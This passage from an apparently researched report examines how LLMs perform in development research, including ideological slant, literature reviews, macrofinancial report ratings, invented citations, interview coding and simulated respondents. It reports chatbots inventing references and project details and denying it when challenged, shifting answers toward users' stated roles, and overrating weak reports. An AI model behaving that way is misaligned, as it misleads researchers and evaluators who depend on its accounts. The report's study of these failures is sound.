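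Such a model would make equal numbers of errors in each direction. The real models' errors leaned slightly towards intervention, by an average of about 2 in every 100 for commercial models that users can't download and 7 in every 100 for models they can. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate on the free-market results.

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) also found left-leaning assumptions about economic policy consistently across models. Economists therefore worry that chatbots' answers favor the state too much, while McKenna and Tshuma think they sound like the World Bank. Both could be right, because the economists' scale runs from free markets to government intervention, and a model's answers can fall on the interventionist side while leaving out Amin's view that the world economy itself keeps poor countries poor.

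### Whose preferences set the standard

Van der Ven's team counted the absence of radical remedies as a bias. A team of free-market economists could check whether the same 1,512 answers mentioned property rights or the cost of regulation, and would probably find bias as well. Agreement among coders wouldn't settle whether the answers are biased if they all worked from the same list of what to look for.

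The choice of comparison group can reverse a judgment about how environmentalist a chatbot's answers are. Answers from most of the models that Kunkel and colleagues tested look environmentalist compared with the views of the average German, but would probably look cautious compared with those of scholars who want to end economic growth. Neither group is an obvious standard for judging what a chatbot tells a student in Lagos or a planner in Lusatia.

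McKenna and Tshuma explain that their position as two women academics in South Africa, one white and one black, affects what they notice. Anyone can still check whether an answer mentions Rodney, but whether it should mention him depends on its purpose. For a course on African development, the reading lists of several African universities would be a sensible standard. A researcher could also have modernisation theorists, dependency theorists and market economists code the same answers without knowing which came from a chatbot and which from a textbook. If all three groups found the same fault, it would be hard to attribute it to the coders' politics.

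### Changing the question

If a slant disappears when researchers reword the question, the original wording may have caused it. Lee and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt on 16 models, and the gap appeared with every version. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), by contrast, the results depended on the answer options. When models had to choose between socialist and capitalist views on economic topics, most leaned slightly to one side, while the Chinese models Qwen and GLM strongly favoured socialist views. Adding a neutral option produced a more even split.

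A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked Qwen whether Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement are valid. Qwen called them "not entirely valid" in English but reasonable in Chinese.

Information about the user can also change a chatbot's answers. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models statements such as "I am a CFO" and measured how far the environmental attitudes they expressed moved, with emotional concern and thinking each scored from 0 to 10. The average shift was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In related tests, the role of an economic liberal tended to lower the scores, while the role of an employee at an environmental organisation raised them. McKenna saw a similar effect with her own name. ChatGPT put the character "Sioux McKenna"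 in a New York apartment, but when McKenna was logged in, it made the character a researcher in Makhanda, where McKenna works.

A chatbot that leans towards each user's views could make a finance director and a campaigner disagree more, and make each more confident. This complicates the idea that one theory is becoming more common everywhere.

Users and developers can change a chatbot's answers. According to CGIAR, researchers working with iShamba, a service that advises more than 550,000 farmers, refined a GPT-5-based model during 2025 to take gender and language into account. Someone who has read Samir Amin can ask for a dependency theorist's view. But a first-year student who has never heard of him won't know to ask, so the default answer matters most for users like that student.

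### Whether readers notice, and whether they change their minds

Van der Ven calls chatbot answers "oracular", because they arrive in a single text box and an authoritative tone. Some evidence on how students take them comes from a master's course in international development at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. Wageningen University's *Views and Positionality on Development by AI ChatBots* describes an exercise for about 70 students, which others could easily copy:

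1. In a group, choose a well-known policy dilemma about poverty or inequality and define it very clearly.
2. Ask ChatGPT at most six questions about it, preferably building each on the previous answers.
3. Discuss what the conversation showed.
4. Write about 500 words on the dilemma and ChatGPT's position. Where did its facts probably come from? Are the answers complete, or do they miss something crucial? What do they emphasise? Are they optimistic, pessimistic, realistic or unrealistic? What would following them mean in practice? Do they have a political or ideological undercurrent, or are they neutral?
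5. Hand in the report with the full conversation.

The groups discussed their reports a week later. The lecturers say, without giving figures, that students judged the output objective and neutral, although many already knew that ChatGPT could be biased. The students may have been right about some answers, but the lecturers' observation suggests that a general warning about bias doesn't help people recognise it in a fluent answer about a subject they are still learning.

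The exercise would be a better test with two additions. Students could write down the rival explanations they expect before opening ChatGPT, since a missing theory is hard to spot afterwards. They could also ask the first question in several new conversations, to see whether ChatGPT omits a theory regularly or only by chance.

None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's view of poverty or the environment. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may not discount the political content of chatbot text. Kunkel and colleagues report that chatbots strengthened people's intentions to protect the environment in some experiments, but that it remains doubtful whether people's attitudes change or whether they act on those intentions. Those experiments also used chatbots to encourage a behaviour, which is different from leaving a theory out of an explanation.

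Researchers could test directly whether chatbots entrench the mainstream view by randomly assigning students to learn about a country's poverty from a chatbot, a search engine or a textbook chapter. The students would explain that poverty beforehand, straight afterwards and a month later. If chatbots do entrench the mainstream view, the chatbot group should move towards it more than the other two groups and mention fewer alternatives. The textbook group matters because textbooks also leave out theories.

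## Chatbot-written reviews checked against evaluators' own work

Scholars don't agree on why countries are poor, so they can't easily measure how wrong a chatbot's explanation is. Reviews of evidence are easier to check. If a chatbot writes that a project trained tax inspectors, someone can check the project report. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which judges how well the Bank's projects and policies have worked, gave GPT models nine tasks in June 2023. It compared the results with work its staff had already done in the usual way.

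### Nine tasks in June 2023

World Bank IEG mostly used GPT-4, but also used mAI, the Bank's internal chatbot, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 at the time. The staff used only public documents and watched how much time they spent, since saving time was one of their aims.

*Fulfilled Promises*, a World Bank IEG blog post, describes six tasks that went well. ChatGPT wrote code for preparing text, after several rounds of corrections, and added useful comments to existing code. It reproduced a statistical analysis of the Bank's response to the pandemic and accurately summarised an evaluation of the Bank's work in Morocco. GPT-4 also labelled sentences as positive or negative, matching the staff's hand-coded labels 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for IEG's best earlier model. The chatbot version needed monitoring, though, because halfway through one batch it started adding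 sentences that nobody had given it.

The sixth task was to decide from a project's stated objective whether it concerned disaster risk. GPT-4 was right more than 76 percent of the time and mAI about 57 percent, which IEG calls hardly better than tossing a coin. Both figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of the projects concerned disaster risk. If one in five did, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80 percent of the time.

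*Unfulfilled Promises*, by World Bank IEG, describes a failed attempt to use chatbots for a literature review. Staff asked ChatGPT and mAI for a short review of the advantages and challenges of using the Doing Business indicators, which compare how easy countries' rules make it to run a firm. IEG had just finished its own review of the subject, and the chatbots' answers were plausible and overlapped with it. But many of the references ChatGPT listed didn't exist, and a plug-in for finding scholarly papers didn't solve the problem.

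For the last task, staff gave ChatGPT six evaluations of projects to raise more domestic tax and other revenue, and asked it to draw lessons from them. The text read well and its main messages were appropriate, but it described interventions that the projects had never included and cited text that wasn't in the reports. When staff pointed out these errors, ChatGPT generated a denial. The denial was also predicted text, so asking a chatbot whether it has made something up is an unreliable way to check.

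ChatGPT's sound main messages aren't very reassuring either, because advice on raising revenue is fairly standard. A model could recommend simpler rules and better-trained officials without drawing on the six reports. Evaluators read those reports to learn what happened in six particular places, and ChatGPT invented those details.

These were small trials. IEG doesn't say how many references or examples were false, and its staff judged the writing knowing that a machine had produced it. They noticed that the same prompt gave slightly different results each time, and warned that their findings could soon be obsolete, which has since happened for some of the tasks.

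### What recall and precision leave out of sight

After further experiments, IEG gave colleagues more exact advice in the World Bank's *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), a guidance note written with the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. The note reports that the models tested classified text quite well. It gives the example of an evaluation then in progress, where a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 were good enough for a first search of the literature.

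Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the model finds. Precision is the share of the papers it flags that really are relevant. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions, to flag or to reject, that are correct. Suppose a search turns up 1,000 papers on cash payments to poor households, of which 100 are relevant to the review:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the paper | 75 | 50 | 125 |
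| Model rejects the paper | 25 | 850 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75, and precision is 75 ÷ 125, or 0.60. Accuracy is much higher, at (75 + 850) ÷ 1,000, or 92.5 percent, even though the search missed a quarter of the relevant papers. Because 900 of the 1,000 papers are irrelevant, a model that rejected every paper would still be 90 percent accurate.

An analyst reads the 50 wrongly flagged papers next and discards them, which takes some time, but nobody reads the 25 that the model missed. The finished review lists only the studies it includes, so its readers never learn that others existed, or whether those others had something in common. If the model missed papers at random, the conclusions may still hold. But South African studies often call these payments "social grants", and a model that didn't connect the two terms would produce a review that looked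 complete but contained very little about South Africa.

Checking whether the model missed relevant papers takes a lot of work, because only one in 35 of the 875 papers it rejected is relevant. An analyst who reread 100 random papers from the rejected set would expect to find about three relevant ones. About one time in twenty, the analyst would find none and wrongly conclude that the model had missed nothing.

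IEG wants models to score higher when more is at stake, such as when a model judges whether a group of projects met its targets. That is sensible, but a first search needs more caution than IEG's example suggests, because later steps can't recover the papers it misses. Human screeners miss papers too, so a team deciding whether to use a model should also measure its own staff's recall.

### Faithfulness

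Written summaries and syntheses have no list of right answers to compare them with, so the guidance uses other criteria. A faithful text is factually consistent with its source, a relevant one selects the most important content, and a coherent one has good sentences. The 2023 synthesis was coherent but unfaithful, so someone who judged it by how well it read would have passed it.

Researchers can measure faithfulness by splitting a text into separate claims and checking each one against the source. If the source supports 45 of 50 claims, the text is 90 percent faithful. This score counts a wrong date and an invented project equally, so it needs a list of the errors beside it. It also ignores omissions. A summary that leaves out why a project failed can still score 100 percent, and only the relevance check would catch the omission.

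The World Bank's IEG has also published a strategy for adopting AI more consistently across its teams. The strategy relies on practical ethics and "peer governance", and in it IEG promises that quality and rigour will never suffer. IEG expects data scientists and analysts to become more important in its work, so it isn't planning for evaluations without people. It could show whether rigour has suffered by publishing the scores on its own measures for each evaluation in which it used a model.

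### Reading country reports at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tested a task that depends more on judgement. Its staff write regular reports on member countries' economies, and other IMF economists review how well those reports connect the financial system with the rest of the economy. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026), both at the IMF, had GPT models do the same review for 543 reports from 2016 to 2024, leaving out the two pandemic years. The models and the economists rated each report from 1 to 4 in three areas, and for recent years also answered 40 yes-or-no questions.

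The models did fairly well on the yes-or-no questions, giving the same answers as the economists 76 to 81 percent of the time for the 2024 reports. For the ratings, Ganum and Atashbar counted 3 or more as high and anything lower as low, then checked whether model and economist agreed. GPT-4o, the first model they tried, agreed with the economists in 19 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the year. The best later result was 75 percent, for o1 on the 2024 reports. The later models also had a better prompt, with examples of how economists had justified high and low ratings, so the improvement wasn't due only to the newer models.

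The 75 percent hides a lopsided pattern. For the same reports, o1 had a precision of 71 percent and an F1 score of 80 percent. F1 combines the two measures from the literature search:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Based on the three figures, the economists rated roughly 55 of every 100 reports high and 45 low. The model gave high ratings to about 50 of those 55, but also to about 20 of the 45 weak reports, which is almost half.

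GPT-4o scored 72 percent on F1, while rating every report high would have scored about 71 percent. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the model's tendency to rate reports too high may come from its training data, or from the later tuning that makes models helpful. In either case, an institution that used such a model to screen drafts would see most of them rated high, including weak ones.

The models' stated confidence was not much help in spotting their mistakes. Ganum and Atashbar asked the models how confident they were in each answer, and the averages ranged from 81 to 88 percent. Confidence was only slightly lower on open-ended questions, where the models agreed with the economists less often. When the researchers repeated a run with the same model and settings, 93 percent of the yes-or-no answers and 83 percent of the ratings agreed between runs, so some of the disagreement with the economists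 is probably noise.

Differences of half a point or more between the models' ratings and the economists' were also slightly more common for emerging-market and low-income countries. This could mean that the models understand those economies less well, or that the reports on them are harder to judge. Having two economists rate the same reports would help distinguish these explanations, because economists should also disagree with each other more often about reports that are hard to judge.

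### Marking humanities answers in 2023

Unlike the Bank and the Fund, Lozić and Štular (2023) asked chatbots for an original contribution. In *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert*, they put two difficult questions to six chatbots on a subject that combined archaeology, the writing of history, linguistics and genetics. They marked the answers much as peer reviewers would, for factual correctness and for what they added to scholarship, and compared them with human work.

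ChatGPT-4 made the fewest factual errors, closely followed by ChatGPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. Lozić and Štular judged that even ChatGPT-4 couldn't pass an undergraduate humanities exam. All the chatbots could combine existing knowledge, but none produced anything original. They also reported bias in language, bias in citation and what they called neo-colonial bias.

This tests the scholars' objections about whose knowledge counts by using a human standard, which the large audits of chatbot answers lacked. But two questions on one subject can show only that such biases occur. A topic with more of its literature in English might have produced different faults.

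Lozić and Štular also suspected that making language models larger had stopped improving them much. They dated their findings to the third quarter of 2023, and models have since become much better at many things. One of these is citing real sources, which is useful to track because researchers have measured it repeatedly.

### Invented references in current models

In late November 2026, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" in its *Weekend reads* (2026). The claim's accuracy depends mostly on whether the model has to cite from memory.

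*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18 percent. Another early study, by Mugaanyi and colleagues, found rates above 80 percent for prompts that mentioned lower-income countries. They looked the references up in Crossref, a register of publications, so some of the missing items may have been real local reports that nobody had registered, but the result is still a bad sign for development research.

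In the broadest recent test, language models still invented references at high rates. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. The 26 models invented a reference in 55.4 percent of responses overall, and the five released in 2026 did so in 35.3 percent.

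That is higher than GPT-4's 18 percent, but the task was harder. Fifty of the 69 passages were originally published with a fabricated reference, so some may have no real paper that fits. When none fits, the best response is to decline. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time and invented references in 10.2 percent of all its responses, the lowest rate of the models tested. When it did answer, 21.3 percent of its references were invented. Most of the other models never declined.

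Even when a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When it got them wrong, it usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest. In development research, the later names often belong to local partners, who already get the least credit, so these errors could leave them with even less.

Other tests from memory or with ordinary chatbot settings give much lower figures. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, ChatGPT-5 invented 7.13 percent of 2,736 references about orthopaedics, only slightly below the 7.9 percent an earlier study found for the older ChatGPT-4o mini. The newest models do best in *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory without inventing any, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940. Statutes are easier to cite than papers because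 their sections are numbered and a wrong guess may still match a real section. But weaker models invented thousands of sections in the same test, so the newest models' results also reflect a real improvement.

Models rarely make up references when they are given the papers to cite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2 percent of the citations that models chose from a supplied list pointed to something that wasn't on it. Searching the open web is less reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems that could search the web, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse on average than chatbots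 that searched once. When three models were given a tool for checking links, the share of dead addresses in their answers fell below 1 percent.

Training models to search the web may lead them to invent more references when they work offline. In tests without web access, *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that open-weight models released in 2026, whose weights anyone can download, cited far more sources than their 2025 predecessors. Each answer therefore contained more invented references, even where the share that was invented hadn't risen. The paper conjectures that these models learned to cite by using search tools and keep citing when the tools are missing. The same conditions would apply to an evaluator who uses such a model offline, perhaps to protect confidential interviews.

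### Invented references in print

In published papers, by contrast, invented references have so far become more common. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

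Maxim Topaz, who led both this audit and the test of 26 models, told the journalist Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all its references, but a journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added. His audit found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may account for much of the gap, but clinical guidelines rely on reviews, so errors in them spread further.

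A second audit suggests that the true numbers are far higher. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from three preprint servers and the journal archive PubMed Central. Some references always fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only failures above the rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for working papers in social science, law and the humanities that development economists also use.

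For PubMed Central, that comes to about 8,140 invented references in one month, twice as many as Topaz's audit confirmed in more than three years. Precision and recall explain part of the difference. Topaz's team confirmed fabrications individually and skipped references without a PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology notes that the team's checks estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without proving any single reference false, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate that total. The real figure probably lies between the two.

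Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after peer review. Where an invented reference named a real scholar, that scholar tended to have more publications and citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to be by prominent scholars, which fits the tests in which chatbots favoured famous researchers.

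The rise in print is consistent with the models improving. Topaz says a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the chatbots of 2025, and many authors use free or older ones. If the newest models and automatic checks spread, the rate in print should start to fall during 2027. A journal could speed this up by looking up every reference on submission, which takes little work compared with asking reviewers to do it.

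Looking up references would not have caught the invented examples in IEG's synthesis, because the six reports it drew on were real. Zhao and colleagues think that citations to real sources that don't support the claim are more common than invented citations and harder to detect. Neither the two audits nor the test of 26 models counted these mismatches. Finding them requires a faithfulness check, in which someone reads the cited source.

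## Machine coding of interviews with refugees

When the IMF compared its models' ratings with those of its economists, large differences were slightly more common for emerging and low-income economies. Even a small imbalance like this can mislead researchers, because errors that fall mostly on one group can look like a real difference between groups. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found many such errors when they used LLMs to analyse interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. The interviewees were Rohingya refugees from Myanmar and Bangladeshis living nearby, whom the study calls hosts.

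### Coding parents' hopes

Researchers who interview hundreds of people compare the answers by attaching labels, known as codes, to passages in the transcripts. If a father says he wants his daughter to become a doctor, a coder might label the answer "ambition: secular job". The researchers can then count how often each code appears in interviews with refugees and with hosts.

In the 2,407 open-ended interviews, parents discussed their hopes for their eldest child. A typical interview had about 13 questions, and the answers averaged 14 words. Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts, developed a set of codes from what parents had said, and coded 789 interviews by hand. They separated ambitions, such as a particular job or level of schooling, from aspirations, such as living with dignity. Other codes recorded whether parents had the money and knowledge to help their child, or relied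 on God.

Ashwin and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 19 of the codes. For each code, the prompt gave a definition and four examples, and the model had to interpret the answer before choosing a label. The alternative was iQual, which all three researchers had helped to develop. It trains a small program for each code on the sociologists' labels, so the program learns how they used that code in these interviews.

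iQual had an average F1 score of 0.54 on 200 interviews the team held back for testing, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT and less than 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2. Many of the codes are rare, which makes high scores difficult. Even so, iQual's label for a single answer is not reliable.

All three LLMs applied most codes too often. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 in the sociologists' coding but about 3 in ChatGPT's. Someone using ChatGPT's labels would have concluded that these parents' hopes were far more secular than the sociologists found.

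iQual had one advantage in the comparison. It learned from hundreds of coded interviews, while the LLMs saw four examples per code. Some of those examples also didn't fit life in a refugee camp well, such as a parent who pays for a science summer camp every year and a parent who is saving for college and thinking about the application. Better examples might have helped the LLMs.

### How errors become findings

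In a hypothetical study, researchers interview refugees and hosts, and 40 percent of each group express an ambition for their child. A model detects 80 percent of these cases among hosts but only 60 percent among refugees, perhaps because refugees express ambitions in ways that are rare in its training data. It never codes an ambition where there is none. The measured rates are therefore 32 percent for hosts and 24 percent for refugees, and the researchers publish a gap of 8 percentage points that doesn't exist.

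Researchers usually estimate such gaps with a regression. Let x be 1 for a refugee and 0 for a host, and let the error be the model's label minus the correct one, with 1 meaning that the ambition is present and 0 that it isn't. The slope of the regression is the estimated gap, and the errors shift it by

bias = cov(error, x) / var(x)

The average error is −0.08 among hosts and −0.16 among refugees. With two groups of equal size, the covariance between x and the error is −0.02 and the variance of x is 0.25. The bias is therefore −0.02/0.25 = −0.08, which is the whole gap.

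A significance test would not show that this gap is false. Its standard error is about 2 percentage points, which puts the gap four standard errors from zero and makes it statistically significant at any conventional level. Collecting ten times as many interviews would only make the false result look more certain.

If the model had detected 80 percent of cases in both groups, it would have found a rate of 32 percent in each and no gap. Equal error rates can still shrink a real gap, though. If 40 percent of hosts and 20 percent of refugees really had an ambition, the model would find it in 32 and 16 percent, reducing the gap from 20 points to 16. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction between random errors, which weaken the associations that researchers find, and systematic errors, which push their estimates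 in a particular direction.

### Errors that depended on the speaker

To look for this problem in the real interviews, Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each model's errors were related to the speaker's refugee status, education, sex, income, experience of trauma and other characteristics. iQual's errors were related to these characteristics for one of the 19 codes. For ChatGPT, the appendix shows a statistically significant relationship for six of the 12 codes about aspirations and ambitions.

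Some of these errors changed the conclusions. With the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their children, and the child's sex made no clear difference. With ChatGPT's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents appeared to have low ambitions more often for sons than for daughters.

ChatGPT also overused the code "no ambition", most of all for parents with little schooling. Other characteristics being equal, it wrongly added the code to about six more of every 100 answers from parents with no schooling than from parents with ten years of it. This looks like a stereotype, but ChatGPT overused the code less for refugees than for hosts, so its errors didn't consistently favour the better-off.

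The study can't establish what caused the errors. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect preconceptions the LLMs acquired from their training data. Translation may also have contributed, because the models worked from machine translations from Bengali into English, and some interviews had already been translated from Rohingya into Bengali. The test of bias may make iQual look slightly better than it is. It covered 667 interviews, far more than the 200 held back from training, so iQual had probably trained on many of them.

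In the preprint, Ashwin and colleagues conclude that researchers need some expert coding anyway, to check an LLM for bias, and that training a small model on that coding is "probably preferable" to using the LLM. They soften this to "may be preferable" in the journal version, published online in 2025.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the preprint are now very old. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested newer ones on the simpler task of identifying the main unmet need in a refugee's account of life in a camp. In April 2026 they ran 46 configurations of models from six companies on 150 transcripts and compared the results with those of two experienced coders. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

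Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two human coders. Letting a model reason before it answered raised scores considerably, from 0.65 to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The remaining errors were concentrated in sensitive subjects. Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of the reliable models and found that 13 had particular trouble with physical safety. Six were weak at recognising discrimination because they tended to record the service that someone had been refused instead. If a clinic turned a woman away because of her ethnicity, such a model would report that she needed medical treatment. In a camp where one minority suffers most of the discrimination, this error would occur more often in that minority's interviews, even if the model had no information about who was speaking.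 Only 19 transcripts concerned discrimination, so the evidence is thin. A "strong" model got at most one of them wrong and a "weak" one at least four.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the transcripts in English from the researchers' outlines, partly because refugees who agree to an interview about their needs haven't agreed to help test AI. The study therefore can't show whether errors vary with a real speaker's education, sex or origin. The team discloses that the study comes from KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that offers AI coding. The team also writes that nobody had published research on LLM coding in displacement settings, but the Rohingya preprint had been out since 2023.

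Other evidence suggests that the type of code matters. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute used models to identify occupations in Swahili interview answers, and the institute's *AI in qualitative research* reports that this worked, with some caveats. Occupations are usually easier to recognise than aspirations.

High agreement with human coders doesn't guarantee correct conclusions either. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 LLMs and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, mostly by missing a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for classifying ideology. Results close to the threshold of statistical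 significance were the most likely to be wrong, and a model's accuracy explained little of the variation in risk.

In the same study, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings of the prompt. A researcher could easily cheat this way, and a reader who saw only the chosen prompt couldn't tell that the researcher had tried others.

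Newer models clearly code better than those in the Rohingya study, so its accuracy figures are now a poor guide to how well a good LLM can code. Its test for bias is still worth running, and the most direct way would be to have current models code the 789 interviews that the sociologists coded, then repeat the test by speaker.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers ask a model to answer survey questions as a particular person would. They give it a profile, such as a 34-year-old woman with primary schooling who lives in a camp.

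The idea began with encouraging results. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes how Horton gave LLMs different preferences, put them through well-known economic experiments, and got results broadly similar to people's. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) summarises later tests by Bisbee and colleagues, which found that the averages could look right even when the spread of answers and the relationships between them differed from those in real surveys. The answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and over time. *Polypersona* (2025) describes similar evidence that GPT respondents' answers vary less than people's and lead to different regression results.

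*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which uses an American attitude survey and the World Values Survey, reports a second distortion. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes it as LLMs treating identity as "more predictive of attitudes" than it is.

An extreme, invented example shows how both distortions can have the same cause. Suppose that 60 percent of the men in a camp and 40 percent of the women want to move abroad. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their sex, all of the simulated men will want to move and none of the simulated women will. Disagreement within each sex disappears, and the gap between the sexes grows from 20 percentage points to 100. An aid agency using these results might offer migration advice only to men.

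Fewer tests cover poorer countries, and many of the non-Western ones come from fairly rich places:

- Chile: González-Bustamante (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared 189,696 simulated profiles with a national survey. Accuracy was above 90 percent for questions about trust, but it varied a lot between questions.
- Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates: *Beyond WEIRD* reports that GPT-4's answers were reasonably similar to people's on average, but that they tended to correlate less well with human answers there than in the United States.
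- Kenya: GeoPoll surveyed more than 1,000 people by phone and created simulated respondents with the same age, sex, education and region. It found the simulated answers "almost always wrong". GeoPoll sells surveys of real people, and its account of the test gives this verdict without error rates.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), which also covers earlier work on Egypt, concludes from such studies that results vary with the country, questionnaire and modelling choices. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that worked in one country will work in another.

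Simulation seems least suited to questions about what people have been through. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* also describes a Korean study in which simulated in-depth interviews reproduced some of the participants' opinions but not their personal experiences. A model can predict that a refugee fears going home, but it has no information about what happened to her family.

UN agencies are nevertheless interested, because surveys in crises are slow and expensive and miss many people. In August 2026 the refugee agency UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank and Stanford University launched a competition to predict answers from four unreleased survey programmes in 15 countries. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues explain in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that the organisers run each team's code themselves and return only a score. Nobody outside sees the answers,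 so no model can have memorised them. The scoring also rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty, so answers that a model rates as 70 percent likely should be right about 70 percent of the time.

This test is much better than most, but it can cover only people who answered a survey. The organisers hope that models could estimate what people who skip questions or drop out would have said. A model that accurately predicts the answers of people who stayed could still be wrong about those who didn't answer, because the two groups may differ.

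### Correcting estimates with human coding

Researchers can keep most of the speed of machine coding and remove much of the bias if people code some of the interviews as well. The basic method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of interviews from each group.
2. Have trained people code them without seeing the model's labels.
3. Run the model on the same interviews and measure how far its figure for each group differs from the human one.
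4. Add that difference to the model's figure for all the other interviews.

In the invented example, the sample would show that the model's figure for ambitions is about 8 percentage points too low for hosts and 16 too low for refugees. Adding these corrections to the model's figures of 32 and 24 percent gives 40 percent for both groups, which removes the false gap.

Statisticians have developed versions of this method for regressions. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced one called design-based supervised learning, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes another, prediction-powered inference. Free software exists for both. Both methods work even when the model is poor, but a poor model saves less human effort.

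If people code an additional 200 interviews from each group, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. The false, uncorrected gap appeared more precise, with a standard error of 2 points. Using only the 400 human-coded interviews would give a standard error of 4.9 points, so the model's labels help, but much less than having people code 2,000 more interviews would.

Because of that loss of precision, the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, though they brought false positives down to the intended rate. When the researchers used 100 human labels and no LLM, false positives occurred about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. A small project that wants to avoid false claims may do better with a modest amount of careful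 human coding.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts code 5 to 10 percent of the texts. For the Cox's Bazar interviews, that would be 120 to 240, far fewer than the 789 the sociologists coded. A code that appears in one in fifty interviews would then turn up only two to five times, which is too few to compare errors between refugees and hosts. Researchers interested in rare codes or small minorities need to sample the relevant interviews more heavily and adjust for this afterwards.

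Simulated surveys can be corrected in a similar way, using real answers from a limited number of people. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compare prompting, further training and this kind of correction in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. Researchers still have to reach the people concerned, including those who are hard to interview, because a sample that leaves people out can't show how wrong the model is about them.

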